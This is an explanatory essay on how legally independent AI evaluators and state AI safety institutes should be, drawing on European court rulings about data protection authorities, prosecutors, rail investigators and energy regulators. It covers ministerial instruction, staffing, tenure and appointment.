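# What legal independence should AI evaluators and safety institutes have?

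## Who evaluates AI, and what it means in law to be independent

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models to learn what they can do, what harm they could cause and how well their safeguards hold. An AI evaluator is any person or body that does this testing and reports the result. The developer, the company that builds the model, tests first and usually tests most. Outside organisations and government bodies also test some models, sometimes with access before release, called pre-deployment access. Ministers, customers and insurers mostly can't inspect a model themselves, so they rely on what evaluators report. How far they can rely on it depends on the evaluator's skill and independence. An evaluation is independent if no one with a stake in the result was in a position to shape it.

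For decades, European courts have decided cases about the independence of judges, prosecutors, data protection authorities and others. The courts were not considering AI, but their rulings describe in detail when outsiders may rely on a body that claims to be neutral. It is therefore worth comparing the bodies that now test AI with the standards in those rulings.

### The bodies that judge AI models

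Developers' own teams have the best access and the least independence. A manager can reassign the testers, and the company alone decides what to do about a bad result.

Private evaluators are outside organisations, some of them nonprofits, that test models by agreement with the developer or through public access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most of them had only an ordinary user's access, and those with more worked under confidential, one-off contracts. A few have since gained more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI followed in November with a pilot for four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of the four, Apollo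 Research, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company still controls the terms, whether it invites outside evaluators or hires them.

An AI auditor has the narrower, more formal job of checking a company's systems or practices against a stated standard and giving an opinion that others rely on. For example, a private evaluator might report that a model can help with a cyberattack, while an auditor might report whether the company followed its published safety policy for that case. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) identifies as the first American statute to require outside audits of large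 AI developers. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and the annual audits start in 2028. In California and Connecticut, audits are voluntary. California's law lets organisations earn an official designation as independent verifiers. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, and a company that passes can obtain what the statute calls "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so an audit there may help the company in court.

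AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced models and advise government, whatever their official names. Many are government-embedded, meaning they are part of a ministry or agency and have no legal personality or statute of their own. Their findings are not licenses. Rob Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the American institute until January 2025, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) a worry that people would mistake its tests for safety certification. Staff kept repeating that the institute was not a certification agency and tested for a narrow set of risks.

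The findings of two further kinds of body have legal force. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated under EU law to certify that products meet legal requirements. Notified bodies have certified medical devices for years, and the EU's AI Act uses them for some high-risk systems. A regulator enforces the law directly. The EU's AI regulators are the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and oversees general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules.

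| Body | Who pays | Who can instruct it | What follows from its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The developer's managers | Whatever the developer decides |
| Private evaluator | Developers, donors or governments | Its own management; the access agreement limits its scope | A report with no legal effect of its own |
| AI auditor | Usually the company under audit | Its own management, within the contract and any statute | An opinion; in Illinois, one the developer must obtain every year from 2028 |
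| AI safety institute | Taxpayers | Ministers or agency heads, unless a statute forbids it | Advice to government; developers act on it if they choose |
| Notified body | The manufacturer that applies | Its own management, under a national authority's supervision | A certificate that some products need before sale |
| Regulator | Taxpayers, sometimes fees | Depends on its statute | Binding orders and fines |

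The last column matters when comparing these bodies with the ones in the case law. Judges and regulators make binding decisions, while most AI evaluators only report. Evaluators are therefore closer to expert witnesses or investigators than to judges, and a standard that European courts developed for decision-makers may be too strict for them or impose the wrong requirements.

### The two courts

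The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law. Its rulings bind the 27 member states and the EU's institutions, including the AI Office. Cases reach it mainly when the European Commission sues a member state for breaking EU law or when a national court asks it what EU law means.

Independence entered the Court's work through that second route. Only a "court or tribunal" may send a question, so the Court had to decide which bodies qualify. The European Court of Justice's *Independence of the Judiciary* (2024), a digest of its case law, lists the factors: whether the body has a basis in law, is permanent, has compulsory jurisdiction, hears both sides, applies rules of law and is independent. In December 2023 the Court refused a question from three members of Poland's Supreme Court because the way they were appointed meant they were not an independent and impartial tribunal. By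 then it had already applied the same criteria in other fields, including the right to a fair hearing and the European arrest warrant, where the independence of prosecutors was at issue. It also heard cases under separate statutes about regulators of data protection, energy and telecommunications.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with 46 member states. It has ruled on the independence of courts, court-appointed experts, and officials who investigate deaths at the hands of police or soldiers. If a final judgment finds that a state violated the treaty, the state must remedy the violation, but the court can't order a company or an institute to do anything.

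Germany is subject to both courts and the United States to neither. Britain is subject to the Strasbourg court, but since it left the EU, new rulings from Luxembourg have not been binding there, with small exceptions. The EU itself has not joined the Convention, so nobody can take the AI Office to Strasbourg directly. The two courts do take account of each other's judgments. In the Polish case, the Luxembourg court relied partly on a 2021 Strasbourg judgment about appointments to the same chamber.

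### When the case law binds

These rulings bind an AI institute only where a statute or treaty applies them to it. Elsewhere they are a standard of comparison, and a government that falls short of that standard does not break European law.

The leading judgment, *Commission v Germany* (2010), drew a general-sounding standard of independence from a particular text. The European Court of Justice held that data protection authorities must be free from any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the state's. A 1995 EU directive required these authorities to act "with complete independence" but did not define the phrase, so the Court began with the usual meaning. For a public body, independence normally means that it can act completely freely, without taking instructions or coming under pressure. The Court read the word "complete" as also requiring a power to make decisions free from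 any direct or indirect external influence. It then considered the directive's purpose, noting that the authorities guard a fundamental right and have to balance privacy against the free movement of data. Finally, it read the directive in the same way as a parallel regulation, which forbids the EU's own data protection authority to seek or take instructions from anybody.

Much of this argument depends on the phrase in the directive, and an institute that a minister set up by announcement has no such phrase to interpret. Independence also doesn't mean the same thing in every statute that mentions it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois requires its auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. As worded, the second requirement covers financial ties to developers but not instructions from the state.

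There is still a decent reason to use the European standard as a yardstick. The Court explained that independence existed to make supervision effective and reliable for the sake of the people affected by the authorities' decisions, not as a privilege for the authorities or their staff. People who rely on a safety test have a similar interest in undistorted results. The authorities' task of balancing rights has less of a parallel in AI evaluation. Measuring whether a model can design a pathogen is closer to laboratory work than to weighing privacy against trade, although deciding which risks to test for and what counts as too dangerous does require some weighing of competing interests.

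### Independent of whom?

The German case also shows that a supervisor can be independent of the companies it oversees but not of the government. In the German Länder, the federal states, the authorities that supervised private companies' handling of data were under state scrutiny, which meant that the regional government could influence their decisions or cancel and replace them. The companies had no such power. Germany argued that the directive required only functional independence, meaning independence from the parties a body oversees, and that a body subordinate to a ministry could still have it. It described state scrutiny as the administration checking itself. The Court rejected that reading. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2010), an EU authority that had intervened in the case on the Commission's side, concluded that a supervisor must not be part of government, since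 the government may itself be an interested party.

Governments have an interest in AI because they buy models, want AI companies to invest in their countries, and use the technology in defence. A ministry that has just announced a partnership with a developer might not welcome a finding by its own institute that the developer's new model is unsafe.

No minister can tell a private evaluator such as METR what to find, but METR needs developers to give it access. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the developer and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, a large consultancy, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and it conceded when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's fees may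 be too small a share of Accenture's income to make it dependent. Accenture may therefore meet the definition even though Anthropic chose it and pays it.

A body can also lack both kinds of independence. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government and receives £66 million a year in public money, but it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

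Independence from government and independence from developers can conflict. Reich thought that companies agreed to government testing partly out of self-interest. An official test let them say that someone else had checked their systems, and it might help with liability if something went wrong. If that is right, an institute gets some of its access from being part of the state, and developers might be less willing to cooperate if it separated. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the work, while public authorities set minimum requirements for independence and competence and punish negligent audits. They argue that governments struggle to keep enough specialists, and that private auditing keeps power over AI from gathering in one institution. Their auditors would have to be free of both commercial and political influence, which is difficult while they need developers'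 permission to work.

### Instruction, removal, appearance, money and access

Outsiders can influence an evaluation body in several ways, and a law that blocks one may leave the others open. The most direct way is to give orders. Freedom from instruction means that no minister or other outsider may lawfully tell the body what to decide or find. But a minister who can dismiss the director at will seldom needs to give orders, so courts also look for security of tenure, which is protection from removal before the end of a fixed term, except on grounds set by law. The appearance of impartiality requires that a reasonable observer have no legitimate ground to doubt the body's neutrality. A body can fail that test even if no one has done anything wrong, for example when an evaluator joined last month from the developer under test.

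The case law applies less well to evaluators' funding and access. Courts have dealt with judges' pay and regulators' budgets, but in those cases the state normally pays, not the party under scrutiny. The 1995 directive gave data protection authorities a legal power to obtain the data they needed, so the Court could concentrate on who might pressure them. AI evaluators seldom have such a power. The Illinois audit law does set access requirements, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but a private evaluator working by invitation gets only what the developer agrees to give.

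*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate findings without undue influence from developers or infrastructure providers. It adds two conditions that a legal definition might omit, which are that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Its example is a joint exercise on AI agents that several countries' institutes carried out in 2025. Singapore and Britain led the testing. Kenya's institute built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, and its staff co-authored the resulting report. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model, but they note that this doesn't settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. A legal guarantee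 that no one could give the institute instructions would not have settled that either.

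## Freedom from government instruction

A minister can order a public body to change its findings, or influence them less openly by reviewing its decisions afterwards, controlling its staff's promotions or writing the rules it has to apply. Between 2010 and 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on all of these methods, in cases about data protection authorities, prosecutors, rail accident investigators and an energy regulator. How much independence from government the court required depended on the wording of the EU law at issue, and especially on whom the body was supposed to be independent of.

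### State scrutiny in Germany

The strictest standard is complete independence, which the Court set out in 2010 in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07) when it ruled against state scrutiny of data protection authorities in the German Länder.

This scrutiny applied only to the authorities that supervised private companies. The European Court of Justice noted that the commissioners who supervised public bodies answered only to their parliaments, and that those bodies could not normally instruct them. A government could therefore override a decision about a company's use of data, but normally not a decision about its own use of data.

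That arrangement makes sense if the only danger is pressure from those being supervised. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the EDPS that a government might have interests of its own. The Court noted that a government might be a partner in a company's data processing through a public contract or joint project, want access to the company's databases for tax or police work, or be lenient with a firm that mattered to the regional economy.

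The Court accepted that the Länder only meant to make sure the authorities obeyed the law, and it cited no example of a government putting pressure on an authority. Advocate General Mazák, who advised the Court before it ruled, had thought that the lack of examples defeated the Commission's case. SCL's *The Independence Illusion*, a critical commentary on the judgment, quotes with approval his advice that the Commission had to establish, not merely assert, that oversight hindered the authorities.

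The judges disagreed. They held that the "mere risk" of political influence over the authorities' decisions was enough to hinder independent work, for two reasons. The first was "prior compliance", in which an authority learns which decisions a ministry will reverse and may stop making them, so the ministry never needs to intervene. The second was that guardians of the right to private life had to remain above any suspicion of partiality, which was impossible for an authority under government control.

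Staff at an AI safety institute could fall into the same habit. If a ministry twice asks its institute to rewrite the summary of a critical report, the staff may soften the third summary before they send it, and there would be no record of a minister asking them to.

SCL's objection still has some force. Germany told the Court that its system had worked for almost 30 years and had been a model for data protection laws elsewhere, and the Court condemned it without proof that it had harmed anyone. But prior compliance would be very hard to prove, because the evidence would consist mostly of decisions that officials never took, so a rule that required such proof would protect almost nobody. The risk test is best understood as assessing how a government has set up an institution. If an institute fails it, outsiders have reason to want a second opinion on its reports, but they have not learned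 that any particular measurement is wrong.

### An authority inside the Austrian Chancellery

Austria's Data Protection Commission (DSK) had more formal legal protection than an AI institute inside a ministry usually has. Its six members served five-year terms, and a statute declared them independent and free from instructions of any kind. Professional bodies, the federal states and the president of the Supreme Court proposed five of the six.

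Austria still lost *Commission v Austria* (2012), case C-614/10. The Court of Justice of the European Union called the ban on instructions an essential condition, but held that it could not by itself keep out all external influence. Austria had argued that the DSK was independent enough to count as a court or tribunal under EU law, and so must be independent enough to supervise data protection. The Court refused to apply the test for courts and tribunals to data protection supervisors, because "complete independence" had its own meaning.

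The Court then found fault with the managing member's position, the office's staffing and the Chancellor's right to information. An institute could have any one of these faults without the others.

#### The managing member's superior

The DSK's sixth member had to be a lawyer from the federal administration. Under the DSK's internal rules, that person became its managing member and ran the day-to-day business. An official of the Federal Chancellery, the department of Austria's head of government, had always held the post.

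The Court's objection would also have applied to an official from any other federal department. Under the civil service law, a superior could guide an official's work, correct mistakes, encourage promotion and assign tasks. The ban on instructions might prevent the superior from telling the managing member how to decide a case, but the superior would still assess that member's performance. The Court found it conceivable that an official hoping for promotion would do what the superior wanted without being told.

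Austria replied that the DSK had chosen this arrangement itself, since it wrote its own internal rules and could change them. The Court held that this made no difference, because the link to the official's department existed regardless of how the official was chosen, and Austria had to guarantee independence by law.

Like the managing member, the director of a government-embedded institute usually has a superior in the ministry who assesses the director's work. A minister's public promise not to interfere with test results would serve the same purpose as Austria's ban on instructions, but the ban was in a statute.

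#### The office and its staff

The Chancellery also had to provide the DSK's equipment and staff, and the people who worked in the DSK's office were Chancellery officials. They took technical instructions only from the DSK's chairman and managing member, but the Chancellery remained their employer and had the same supervisory powers over them that a superior had over the managing member.

Austria argued that this could not matter, because the office only carried out the members' decisions. The Court noted that the members worked part-time alongside other jobs and that the workload was heavy, so in practice they relied largely on the staff.

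This reasoning seems to fit AI evaluation better than data protection. An institute's board or director may sign the final report, but the testers choose the prompts, decide how long to keep trying to make a model misbehave, and judge whether a strange result is an error. A director free from political pressure can't easily correct for a team under that pressure, because the director sees mostly what the team chose to write down.

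The Court expressly accepted that a supervisory authority need not have a separate budget and that its funding could come under a ministry's budget heading, provided that the way the state supplied staff and equipment did not prevent the authority from acting with complete independence. An institute may therefore appear in a ministry's accounts and still meet the European standard, but it would need control over its own staff.

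#### The Chancellor's right to know

The Federal Chancellor had a right to be informed at all times about all aspects of the DSK's work. Austria defended this right as a democratic link between autonomous bodies and parliament, and said it gave the Chancellor no influence.

The Court held that the Chancellor's right to information could expose the DSK to indirect influence, stressing that the right was unconditional and covered all of the DSK's work. The judgment does not describe how questions alone could influence an authority, but a Chancellor who asked about the same investigation every week would make a preference fairly clear.

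The Court might well have accepted a narrower duty to inform. A statute could probably require an AI institute to warn ministers at once of any urgent danger a test revealed, or to give them finished reports, because neither duty would give them access to every draft and internal discussion. The Court did not say where the limit was, but letting officials see and comment on unfinished findings would be much closer to the arrangement it rejected.

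#### How far the Austrian precedent reaches

The case is the closest precedent for an embedded institute, but the DSK supervised the Chancellery, among others. An AI institute does not normally supervise its own ministry, although it may test models that the ministry wants to buy. Some of the Court's reasoning depended on this overlap, because it concluded that an authority staffed by the officials of a body it supervises cannot be above suspicion. The reasoning about promotion and about unlimited questions does not depend on the overlap, and it applies to an institute with little adjustment.

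Balthasar (2013), in *‘Complete Independence’ of National Data Protection Supervisory Authorities*, read the Austrian judgment as far more moderate than the German one. The Court's acceptance of a ministry budget supports that reading. For an institute's designers, though, the Austrian case is more demanding in practice, because Austria had to change who employed and assessed the staff, while Germany could comply by abolishing a power of review.

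### Prosecutors and a single instruction

The law on the European arrest warrant requires only that a "judicial authority" issue the warrant, and does not contain the words "complete independence". A warrant obliges another member state to arrest a person and hand them over. In 2019 the Court had to decide whether German prosecutors qualified as a judicial authority.

Two Lithuanians and a Romanian, accused of crimes ranging from armed robbery to murder, were contesting their surrender in the Irish courts. Prosecutors in Lübeck and Zwickau had issued the arrest warrants for two of them, OG and PI (cases C-508/18 and C-82/19 PPU). Lithuania's Prosecutor General had issued the warrant for the third, PF (case C-509/18). OG and PI argued that German prosecutors belonged to a hierarchy headed by a justice minister, and that this created a risk of political involvement.

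The Court had already ruled in 2016 that police services and justice ministries were not judicial authorities, as eucrim's *German Public Prosecution Office is not a “Judicial Authority”* recounts. Prosecutors were a harder case, since the Court accepted that the term could also cover authorities other than judges that take part in administering criminal justice. But according to its press release, *German public prosecutor’s offices do not provide a sufficient guarantee of independence* (2019), such an authority must weigh the evidence for and against the suspect objectively, without a risk of outside instructions, so that the decision to issue the warrant is beyond doubt its own.

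German prosecutors failed the test because German law did not rule out an instruction from a Land's justice minister in a particular case. The test concerned what the law allowed, so evidence that ministers seldom used the power, or had not used it against OG or PI, would not have helped Germany. The Lithuanian Prosecutor General passed because Lithuanian law guaranteed the office's independence from the executive. The Court left the Irish Supreme Court to determine whether a suspect could properly challenge the Prosecutor General's decision before a court.

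The requirement is this strict because member states execute one another's warrants on the basis of mutual trust, without repeating the investigation. An Irish judge has little chance of discovering that a minister was behind a German warrant, so German law has to provide the guarantee against such interference. Similarly, if governments agreed to accept one another's AI test results without repeating the tests, they would need to know who could have interfered with those results.

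Two later cases show how much the rule depends on its context. In October 2019, in case C-489/19 PPU, the Court accepted warrants from Austrian prosecutors, subject to conditions. Agence Europe's *Court interprets EU law governing European arrest warrant* reported that the Vienna Regional Court had confirmed the warrant. Austrian ministers could also instruct prosecutors, but an independent court had checked the decision before it took effect.

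In December 2020 the Court declined to extend the rule to the European investigation order, by which one member state asks another to gather evidence (case C-584/19, Court summary published by AEA-EAL, 2020). The directive on investigation orders lists prosecutors among the authorities that may issue one. Prosecutors who were not independent enough of their ministers to order an arrest could therefore still request evidence.

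The Austrian solution is perhaps the more useful of the two for AI institutes. A government that wants to keep its institute inside a ministry could have an outside panel examine the test records and confirm the findings before anyone relies on them. The panel would need enough expertise and access to judge the findings for itself. It would make government instructions harder to hide, though it would not make the institute independent.

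The ministers' power has remained controversial in Germany. A later Bundestag bill, *Drucksache 20/13807*, proposed to rule out such instructions. It noted that the statute set no limits on their content, and argued that the mere suspicion of political use could shake confidence in criminal justice.

### Rail investigators and the transport minister

An accident investigator's job is more like an AI evaluator's. Investigators establish what went wrong and publish their findings, and others decide what to do about them.

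Poland's rail accident investigation body sat within the transport ministry. The European Commission sued Poland in October 2016 under two articles of the 2004 railway safety directive, according to the notice in the EU's Official Journal, *Asunto C-530/16* (2017). In *Railway safety*, which announced the referral, the Commission complained that Polish law did not guarantee that an independent body would investigate serious accidents.

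The directive requires investigators to be independent of infrastructure managers (who run the track), railway companies, the bodies that set charges and allocate capacity, notified bodies, and any party whose interests could conflict with the investigators' task. Investigators must also be functionally independent of the safety authority and of any railway regulator, but the directive does not list ministries.

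In June 2018 the Court nevertheless found against Poland over the investigating body. It described independence as a status that lets a body act completely freely in relation to those it must be independent of, shielded from their instructions and pressure. Poland's investigators were part of a ministry whose minister also controlled the main railway infrastructure manager. The case would have been harder to make against a minister with no railway company to protect.

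The judgment therefore supports the narrow rule that investigators must not depend on a minister who is also responsible for a party they investigate. It doesn't establish that they may never work inside a ministry. The distinction can be a fine one. The Polish body, the State Commission on Rail Accident Investigation, called itself "completely independent in organizational and legal terms" from the entities in the directive, while stating that it carried out its tasks on behalf of the transport minister.

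If this rule were applied to AI, the main question would be what else the parent ministry does. A ministry that holds shares in a developer, or whose industrial programme depends on one, resembles the Polish transport ministry. The rule less clearly covers a ministry whose only link to developers is that it wants them to invest. The phrase "any party whose interests could conflict" might cover such a ministry, but the Polish case involved control of a company. Under the 2010 data protection judgment, by contrast, a government's wish to favour important companies already counted as a conflicting interest.

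### When the government writes the method

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, or BNetzA), which regulates electricity and gas networks, was the subject of another *Commission v Germany* in September 2021 (case C-718/18). The dispute concerned general rules that the government had written for the agency, not orders in individual cases. BNetzA has since taken on a role under the AI Act.

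An electricity or gas network operator has a monopoly in its area, so a regulator has to approve what it charges. The EU's 2009 electricity and gas directives gave that job to national regulators and required them to be independent. German energy law let the federal government issue ordinances on how to calculate the tariffs. Chambers' *ECJ lawyer sees EU infringement of German energy market rules* reported that Advocate General Pitruzzella concluded that the ordinances settled many aspects of the tariffs in advance. The government was thus exercising a power that the directives reserved to the regulator.

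The Court also ruled against Germany. *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, highlights the ruling's new requirement that the regulator be independent of the national legislature as well as the government. This goes further than the 2010 judgment, which had left the legislature free to define an authority's powers. The two judgments are compatible because the energy directives had already assigned particular decisions to the regulator, and a member state could not take them back through national law.

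A commentary on the case, *C-718/18 Commission v. Germany*, explains that such independence is meant to protect regulators from short-term political pressure so that they can serve long-term aims. That purpose is familiar in AI safety, where a finding may be unwelcome during a product launch or trade negotiation but still be important years later.

The German rules continued to bind the agency after the ruling, until the legislature changed them. On the day of the judgment, the Bundesnetzagentur (2021) stated that provisions of EU directives apply directly only in exceptional cases and that this was not one of them.

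In AI evaluation, the counterpart to a tariff formula is a test protocol. A ministry could leave every individual finding to its institute and still decide which abilities the institute measures, how many attempts a tester may make, and what score counts as dangerous. If the threshold is high enough, even an honest tester will report that a model is safe. Some of these choices belong to elected politicians, because how much risk a country accepts is a political matter, but choosing a test that measures a risk accurately is a technical one. No EU directive reserves the design of such tests to a national AI institute, so the 2021 judgment would not prevent a ministry from taking over that work. The judgment does show that, under a ban on instructions, a ministry can still influence findings by setting the methods, unless the law also specifies who chooses them.

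### Who controls a body that ministers cannot instruct?

Germany objected in 2010 that this kind of independence was undemocratic. Voters elect a parliament, the government answers to that parliament, and the administration takes instructions from the government. An authority outside this chain exercises public power over citizens and companies without a minister having to answer for what it does. Data protection authorities could block the use of data or ban its processing, so Germany thought they needed closer scrutiny than most.

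The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that democracy was a principle of EU law and had to guide its reading of the directive, but not that democracy required ministerial instruction. Member states, including Germany, already had public authorities outside the ordinary hierarchy, which had to obey the law and whose actions the courts could review.

The Court also held that an absence of all parliamentary influence would be "inconceivable". Under the judgment, parliament or the government may appoint an authority's management, and the legislature may define the authority's powers and require it to report to parliament on its activities. The data protection directive itself required regular public reports. Politicians can therefore choose who runs an authority and what it is for, and they make these choices openly and usually before a particular case arises. Dismissing an authority's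 head early is different, because it can be a response to a decision the authority has made.

The energy directives also let governments issue general policy guidelines, as long as these did not concern the regulator's own powers and duties. A similar clause for an AI institute might let a minister name biological risks as the government's priority, while leaving the institute to decide how to test for them and what the results mean.

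Critics returned to the democratic objection after the 2021 ruling. The law firm Becker Büttner Held, which advises companies that the BNetzA regulates, warned of a "super-agency" that would set its own law and then apply it, as Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence German network regulator* reported. Some of the firm's clients had a stake in the matter, since they opposed the agency's plans on network fees. But the worry is reasonable, because an authority that writes and applies rules without direction from parliament has a great deal of power. The Court had answered that detailed EU legislation already limited the regulator's discretion and kept it from making the political choices.

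That answer is less convincing for AI institutes. No comparably detailed law governs how to test an advanced model, so an institute with full control over its methods would make more of its own rules than an energy regulator does. Judicial review is also weaker. A company can ask a court to annul a fine or a ban, but the court may be unable to annul a report that has no legal effect. A developer that thinks a test was unfair, or a citizen who thinks it was too lenient, might have no way to challenge it.

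On the other hand, an institute that only reports has far less power than the authorities that worried Germany. The democratic case for ministerial control is weakest when the institute is stating what a model did in a test, and stronger if it can block a release. Parliamentary hearings and published methods would probably be enough for reporting, but blocking a release would also call for a right of appeal.

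### Questions to ask of an institute

1. Does a law require the institute to be independent, and of whom? A minister's announcement can be withdrawn by the next minister.
2. Could a minister or senior official lawfully change, delay or suppress a finding, even once? If so, it is no defence that nobody has done it.
3. Who assesses the director's performance, and does that person work for the ministry?
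4. Are the testers the ministry's employees, and can the ministry move them to other work?
5. What may ministers ask to see, at what stage, and are there any limits?
6. Does the parent ministry own, buy from or promote a company whose models the institute tests?
7. Who decides the test methods and the score that counts as dangerous?
8. If the ministry keeps some control, does anyone outside it check the findings before others rely on them?
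9. Does the institute report to parliament, and can someone harmed by its decisions go to court?

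## Security of tenure, appointment and budget

A minister who is barred from giving orders to an AI institute can still replace its director, merge it into another agency or cut its budget. The two European courts have dealt with removal in detail but have said much less about budgets.

### A supervisor removed by a new constitution

In September 2008 Hungary appointed a data protection supervisor, Mr Jóri, for six years. By law, only death, resignation, a conflict of interest, long incapacity or serious default could end the term early, and the last three required a two-thirds vote in parliament. Hungary then adopted a new constitution, and a transitional provision ended his term when the constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, two years and nine months early. A new authority took over the work, and the president appointed someone else, proposed by the prime minister, to lead it for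 nine years.

In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), case C-288/12, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Hungary had broken the 1995 data protection directive. The directive had no provision on terms of office, so the case again depended on the meaning of "complete independence".

Hungary argued that independence protects the work and not the person doing it, so it mattered little who ran Jóri's office or the new authority as long as both could work freely. Nobody had told Jóri how to decide a case, and the statute that created the new authority forbade it to take instructions from anyone.

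The Court answered with the idea of prior compliance, which it had used against Germany and Austria and which Peers (2014), a commentator on EU law, equates with self-censorship. If a state could break its own rules to end a term early, every supervisor would work under that threat and might decide cases to please the government. States therefore had to let supervisors serve their full terms, unless a ground for early departure applied under rules already in force. As in the German case, the risk of such influence was enough, and the Court did not need proof that Jóri had softened a decision.

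Hungary was free to replace a single supervisor with an authority, but the change could not justify the removal because the new body had essentially the same tasks and inherited the old one's files. Hungary should have made transitional arrangements for Jóri to finish the term. Hungary said that Jóri had not wanted to lead the new authority, but the Court noted that Jóri had never formally resigned. The removal was part of the constitution, but a member state cannot use its own constitution to excuse a breach of EU law.

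Hungary argued that if fear of losing the post can influence a supervisor, so can the hope of a second term or another public job. This is a good point, and the Court did not answer it directly. Hungary's old law allowed one re-election, and some EU statutes also allow a renewal. A single long term without reappointment removes the hope of a second term, but not the hope of another public job.

### When regulators merge

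Spain created a "super-regulator" in 2013 by merging its competition authority with the regulators for telecoms, energy, post and several other sectors. *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities* (Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, 2017) says the official reasons were to save money during austerity and to regulate the industries consistently. It also reports heavy press criticism that the government had picked the new board members for their politics.

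The telecoms regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea, lost their posts because of the merger, less than halfway through six-year terms. EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai* notes that the official journal published the dismissals on 15 October, with effect from 7 October. Other regulators' board members also lost their posts, but only these two sued.

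The EU's telecoms directive was more explicit about dismissal than the data protection directive. From 2009, it allowed a state to dismiss the head of a regulator only if that person no longer met the conditions for the job, which national law had to set in advance. The state also had to announce the dismissal at the time and give the person reasons.

In *Ormaetxea Garai* (19 October 2016), the Court accepted the merger in principle, provided that the new authority was competent, independent, impartial and transparent, and that companies could appeal against its decisions to an independent body. But the dismissals broke the directive. Spanish law listed the grounds for removal, such as permanent incapacity and serious breach of duty, and a merger was not one of them. The Court added that if even one board member risked immediate removal on some other ground, people could reasonably doubt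 the regulator's neutrality.

This judgment leaves governments slightly more room than the Hungarian one. The Court said that a state may reorganise its regulators before their heads' terms end, provided it has rules to ensure that removing the heads early does not harm their independence and impartiality. It did not say what the rules must contain. Advocate General Bot thought that transitional arrangements of the kind Spain had first planned might have been enough. Under Spain's 2011 reform, for example, sitting presidents stayed until their terms ended, and the government appointed new board members only once fewer than six existing members were still serving out their terms. The 2013 law had no such provision.

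A genuine reorganisation therefore does not justify an early removal without safeguards. The Court did not ask in either case whether the government had reorganised to remove someone. That seems sensible, because there is nearly always a respectable reason to merge two public bodies, and a hidden motive is hard to prove. For an AI institute, the safeguard could be a clause in its statute letting the director finish the term if the government renames, moves or merges the institute. The clause would also have to preserve the director's control over testing, or the ministry could keep the director in office but take away the work.

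These two cases apply only partly to AI safety institutes. EU law obliged Hungary and Spain to have someone doing these regulators' work, so the tasks had to continue, and the Court could ask why the officeholders had not stayed in their posts. No comparable law obliges a government to run an AI safety institute, so a government could close one outright.

### Why ordinary civil service protection falls short

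The head of a government-embedded institute will often be a civil servant, with whatever protection civil servants have against unfair dismissal. That protection is not enough for a body to count as a court, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Banco de Santander* (C-274/14), its Grand Chamber judgment of 21 January 2020.

The bank had challenged a tax bill before Spain's Central Tax Tribunal, which sent questions to the EU Court of Justice. In 2000, the Court had accepted Spain's tax tribunals as independent because they were separate from the departments that collected tax and took no instructions from them. In 2020, it reached the opposite conclusion.

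The Spanish cabinet appointed the tribunal's members from the civil service for an indefinite period, on the finance minister's proposal, and could remove them in the same way. A decree said that they worked "wholly independently", but only the general rules of administrative and civil service law governed their removal. The Court found this insufficient because legislation must set specific rules that go beyond ordinary employment protection and limit dismissal to exceptional cases, such as incapacity or a serious breach of duty. Dismissal must also be proportionate and follow a proper procedure.

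The Court also found fault with the appeal procedure. The ministry's Director-General for Taxation could appeal against the tribunal's decisions to a special panel of eight and then sit on that panel. An appeal could change the law only for future cases and left the original decision in place, but the Court thought that the prospect of an appeal put pressure on the tribunal.

The tribunal lost only the right to send questions to the Court in Luxembourg. It kept its other work, and the ordinary courts could still review its decisions. The judgment also describes a looser arrangement that the Court had accepted in 2016, for a review body on which some expert members lacked judges' protection from removal. The members who were judges had that protection and always held a majority of the votes. An AI institute that hires specialists on short contracts could copy this by giving secure terms to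 most of the people who approve its findings.

### Appointment by the government

The 2010 judgment on Germany had already allowed a government to appoint the management of a data protection authority. The same issue arose for energy regulators after Slovakia moved the power to appoint and dismiss the head of its energy regulator from the directly elected president to the government in 2017. The official explanation was that the government was responsible for energy policy. The president objected that the change weakened the regulator's independence, and Slovakia's Constitutional Court asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance.

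In its judgment of 11 June 2020 in Case C-378/19, the Court found no fault with government appointment as such. The 2009 electricity directive does not specify who should appoint a regulator's head, but it requires a fixed term of five to seven years, renewable once, and allows removal during the term only for misconduct or for no longer meeting the directive's conditions. The Court added that legislation must strictly define the power to appoint and dismiss, using objective criteria that are clear, exhaustive and verifiable. It drew this standard by analogy from its 2018 judgment on Poland's rail accident investigators, which suggests that the standard can also apply to bodies that do not issue binding decisions.

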